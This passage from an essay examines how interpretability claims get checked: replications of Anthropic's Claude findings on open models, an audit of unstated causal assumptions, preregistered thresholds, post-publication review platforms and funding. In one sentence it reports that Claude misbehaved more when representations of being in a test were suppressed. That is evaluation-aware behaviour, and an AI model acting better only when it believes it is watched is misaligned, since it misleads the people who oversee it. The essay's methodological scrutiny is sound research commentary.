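The last result matters most. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France and then recall Paris. If so, replacing France with another country in the middle layers should change the answer, and should work better than replacing Paris directly. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude. It is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model combines a general association with France and the idea of a capital city without identifying the country. Nanda considers such interventions some of the paper's best evidence. His test on Qwen did not reproduce the pattern, which he blames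 on the facts in his dataset. He may be right, but until someone repeats the test with better data, the evidence for this step comes mainly from a model that outsiders can't examine.

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated and finds them persuasive, though he says he needed little evidence because he already expected something like this. He is less sure about the finer details. For example, Gurnee and colleagues saw more misbehaviour when they suppressed representations related to being in a test. Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation, that the intervention may simply stop the model from writing words such as "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next.

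He also points out, reasonably, that Qwen is a different and weaker model, so some results should differ. A failure on Qwen therefore can't refute a claim about Claude, and a success only makes the claim more plausible. Outsiders can use open models to test whether a phenomenon is common in language models, but they need Anthropic's permission to test it in Claude.

Outsiders influenced some of Anthropic's tests. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache noted that the paper had not shown that information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory predicts for the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then added an analysis in which Claude received ambiguous input. The early layers represented the ambiguity, while later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. In another new test, Claude's arithmetic got moderately worse while it held a concept in mind. These are useful checks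 on a closed model, but Anthropic chose the commentators and ran the experiments.

### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Even a reader with full access has to know what an experiment assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. For example, if patching a direction activates a dormant pathway, the result doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Claims about SAE features often assume that the SAE recovers the network's own features. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

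In May 2026 Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on four questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | 2 made an explicit causal claim without giving its basis, and 8 implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Is there a test that could refute the claim? | None had a full test, 3 had a partial one, 7 had none |
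| Does a score, such as faithfulness, take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Both papers with a "no" on the last question, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly about how such scores can mislead.

The numbers are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a firm conclusion. If 26% of all papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, about 5% of such samples would still include none of those papers.

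Two people then coded 30 papers independently, but they agreed on the second question only 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance, which was about 42% here:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the fourth question, Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for their assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

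The only result that didn't depend on the coder was that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders had only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains, so this result adds almost nothing to the ten papers.

Lin and Liu's audit also needs checking. They describe Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study as patching 10 heads, although its circuit has 26, and they place Bricken and colleagues' features in GPT-2 instead of a one-layer model. They also record no test that could refute Wang and colleagues' claim. That seems too harsh, because Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed, although they left other assumptions unstated, including the one about dormant pathways.

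Lin and Liu's remedy doesn't depend on these counts. They want researchers to state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain what would change if one were false. Lin and Liu reply to researchers who see their work as engineering that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Their response to the concern about empty boilerplate is that reviewers should look for substance. The proposal would take little work and help replicators see where to start, but the stated assumptions could still be wrong.

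### Thresholds set before the analysis

Researchers can also make their claims easier to check by deciding in advance what counts as success. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this for a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested and detects invalid sequences. He set four thresholds for how closely an explanation had to match the network, then used the same explanation to predict four other networks with different starting weights but the same fixed input and output weights.

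| Measure | Threshold | First network | Other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Largest average squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as for patching |

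The threshold on the first measure is a probability of about 99.99% for the correct answer. The first network reached about 99.98%, which McCann reported as a near-miss without changing the threshold.

He acknowledges that the first network's three passes mean nothing. His explanation was an annotated copy of that network, so its weights matched by definition, and his method for predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. The other four networks were the real test, and all four failed on weights and effects. These failures led to his main finding, that separately trained networks can store the same information in rotated coordinates. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would, but it worked almost normally after he fitted a single rotation. He found much the same in nine Pythia models, which other researchers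 can download.

Fixed thresholds don't help much if the researcher can change what they apply to. McCann had planned to compare the network with a compiled program and to predict the effects with a quick approximation, but he replaced both. The approximation's predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59 in his five networks, and its replacement was bound to pass. He describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan, which overlooks these two. But he disclosed all the changes, so readers can see which results were real tests.

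### Reviewing after publication

Many useful checks never become papers. Lan and colleagues give the example of a researcher who applied causal scrubbing to the indirect-object circuit and recovered only a fraction of the model's original logit difference. This result is in a comment on a forum post, where readers of the paper on the circuit are unlikely to find it.

In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform for continuous reviewing to supplement peer review. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticism of a single plot, with their code, and others could continue unfinished work. Separate pages would collect the arguments for and against proposed guidelines, such as testing a method on random networks. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and would warn everyone following the claim if one of these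 turned out to be wrong. The numbered assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for would make such records much easier to create.

One objection is that a method that works in practice needs no further validation, for example if it steers a model well. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define "well", and that a benchmark can leave out cases that matter after deployment. Another objection is that standards would stifle unusual research. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and each backed by evidence, and that the community should remove arbitrary ones. They also insist that passing a checklist should never count as proof of quality.

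Getting people to take part is the harder problem. Lan and colleagues admit that checking small parts of other people's papers takes time and brings little prestige. They hope public profiles will help by crediting researchers for reviews, replications and negative results, much as GitHub shows a programmer's contributions. They have not yet recruited users, and recognition may not be enough to persuade researchers to spend weeks on a difficult replication. Six of the seven authors list an affiliation with Martian, the company behind the $1 million prize, so Martian is funding research while its staff help propose how the field should judge it.

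### Who pays for interpretability

AI companies employ many of the field's best-known researchers and give them access to models and computing power. Venture capital supports specialist firms such as Goodfire, where Cammarata works. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, two months after its founding. Its first product, Ember, gave customers access to SAE features of Llama models for $0.35 to $1.90 per million tokens. Grant-makers include Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

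Some of this money pays for checks, such as Schmidt Sciences' planned blind test and the comparisons that Martian asks for. But these checks are part of new research rather than replications of results that others have published. Second Look Research, an organisation that Lan and colleagues mention, does aim to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

In the best-documented case of money affecting openness, most high-scoring entrants in ARC's challenge kept their methods secret while they competed for prizes. Funding also affects who can study which model. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, needed access to Claude that Anthropic doesn't give the public.

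Other effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker. Goodfire's investors would presumably benefit if people believed that neural networks are easy to understand, and AI companies would benefit if their models seemed easy to inspect. Contrary Research reports that customers praise Ember, but their praise is not independent testing. Commercial interests also don't all favour the same conclusion. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study neurons directly, there is less need for the SAEs on which Goodfire built its first product. Google DeepMind's team also published results that made its own SAE research look less useful. A financial interest is a good reason to want an independent check, but we can't use it to predict the result.

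### Paying mathematicians to review

Mathematicians now have a programme that pays for checking directly. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation announced that it, OpenAI and Anthropic would commit $15 million in money and other resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported. OpenAI pledged $5 million, and the partners did not say how much the Simons Foundation and Anthropic would each contribute. The foundation will choose among proposals and support workshops, conferences and work on reviewing standards. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide AI tools and computing power.

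OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics shows why published claims need checking. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Some of the remaining 719 have no formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warns that these may contain mistakes.

An interpretability programme could copy the basic arrangement by paying experts for their time and having a foundation choose them, even if AI companies supplied some of the money. The companies would still have some influence, because the foundation might want them to contribute again, but the experts would be more independent than commentators picked by a company. The programme could also pay for the development of standards, including an agreed format for reporting failed replications.

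To check an interpretability claim, a reviewer usually has to run experiments, whereas a mathematician can find a sign error by reading the manuscript. A correct proof also stays correct, while a result that holds in Claude may hold only partly in Qwen. There is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether "V-shape detector" is a good description of a neuron. Compact proofs are an exception, but so far only for very small networks.

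Reviewers of interpretability research would also need access to the model in question, which AI tools and computing power can't replace. For open models, a grant could pay for the work. For closed models, the company would have to let reviewers read and change activations, or run their experiments for them. The company should agree in advance to publish the results whatever they are, because otherwise outsiders might see only the tests that supported the original claim.
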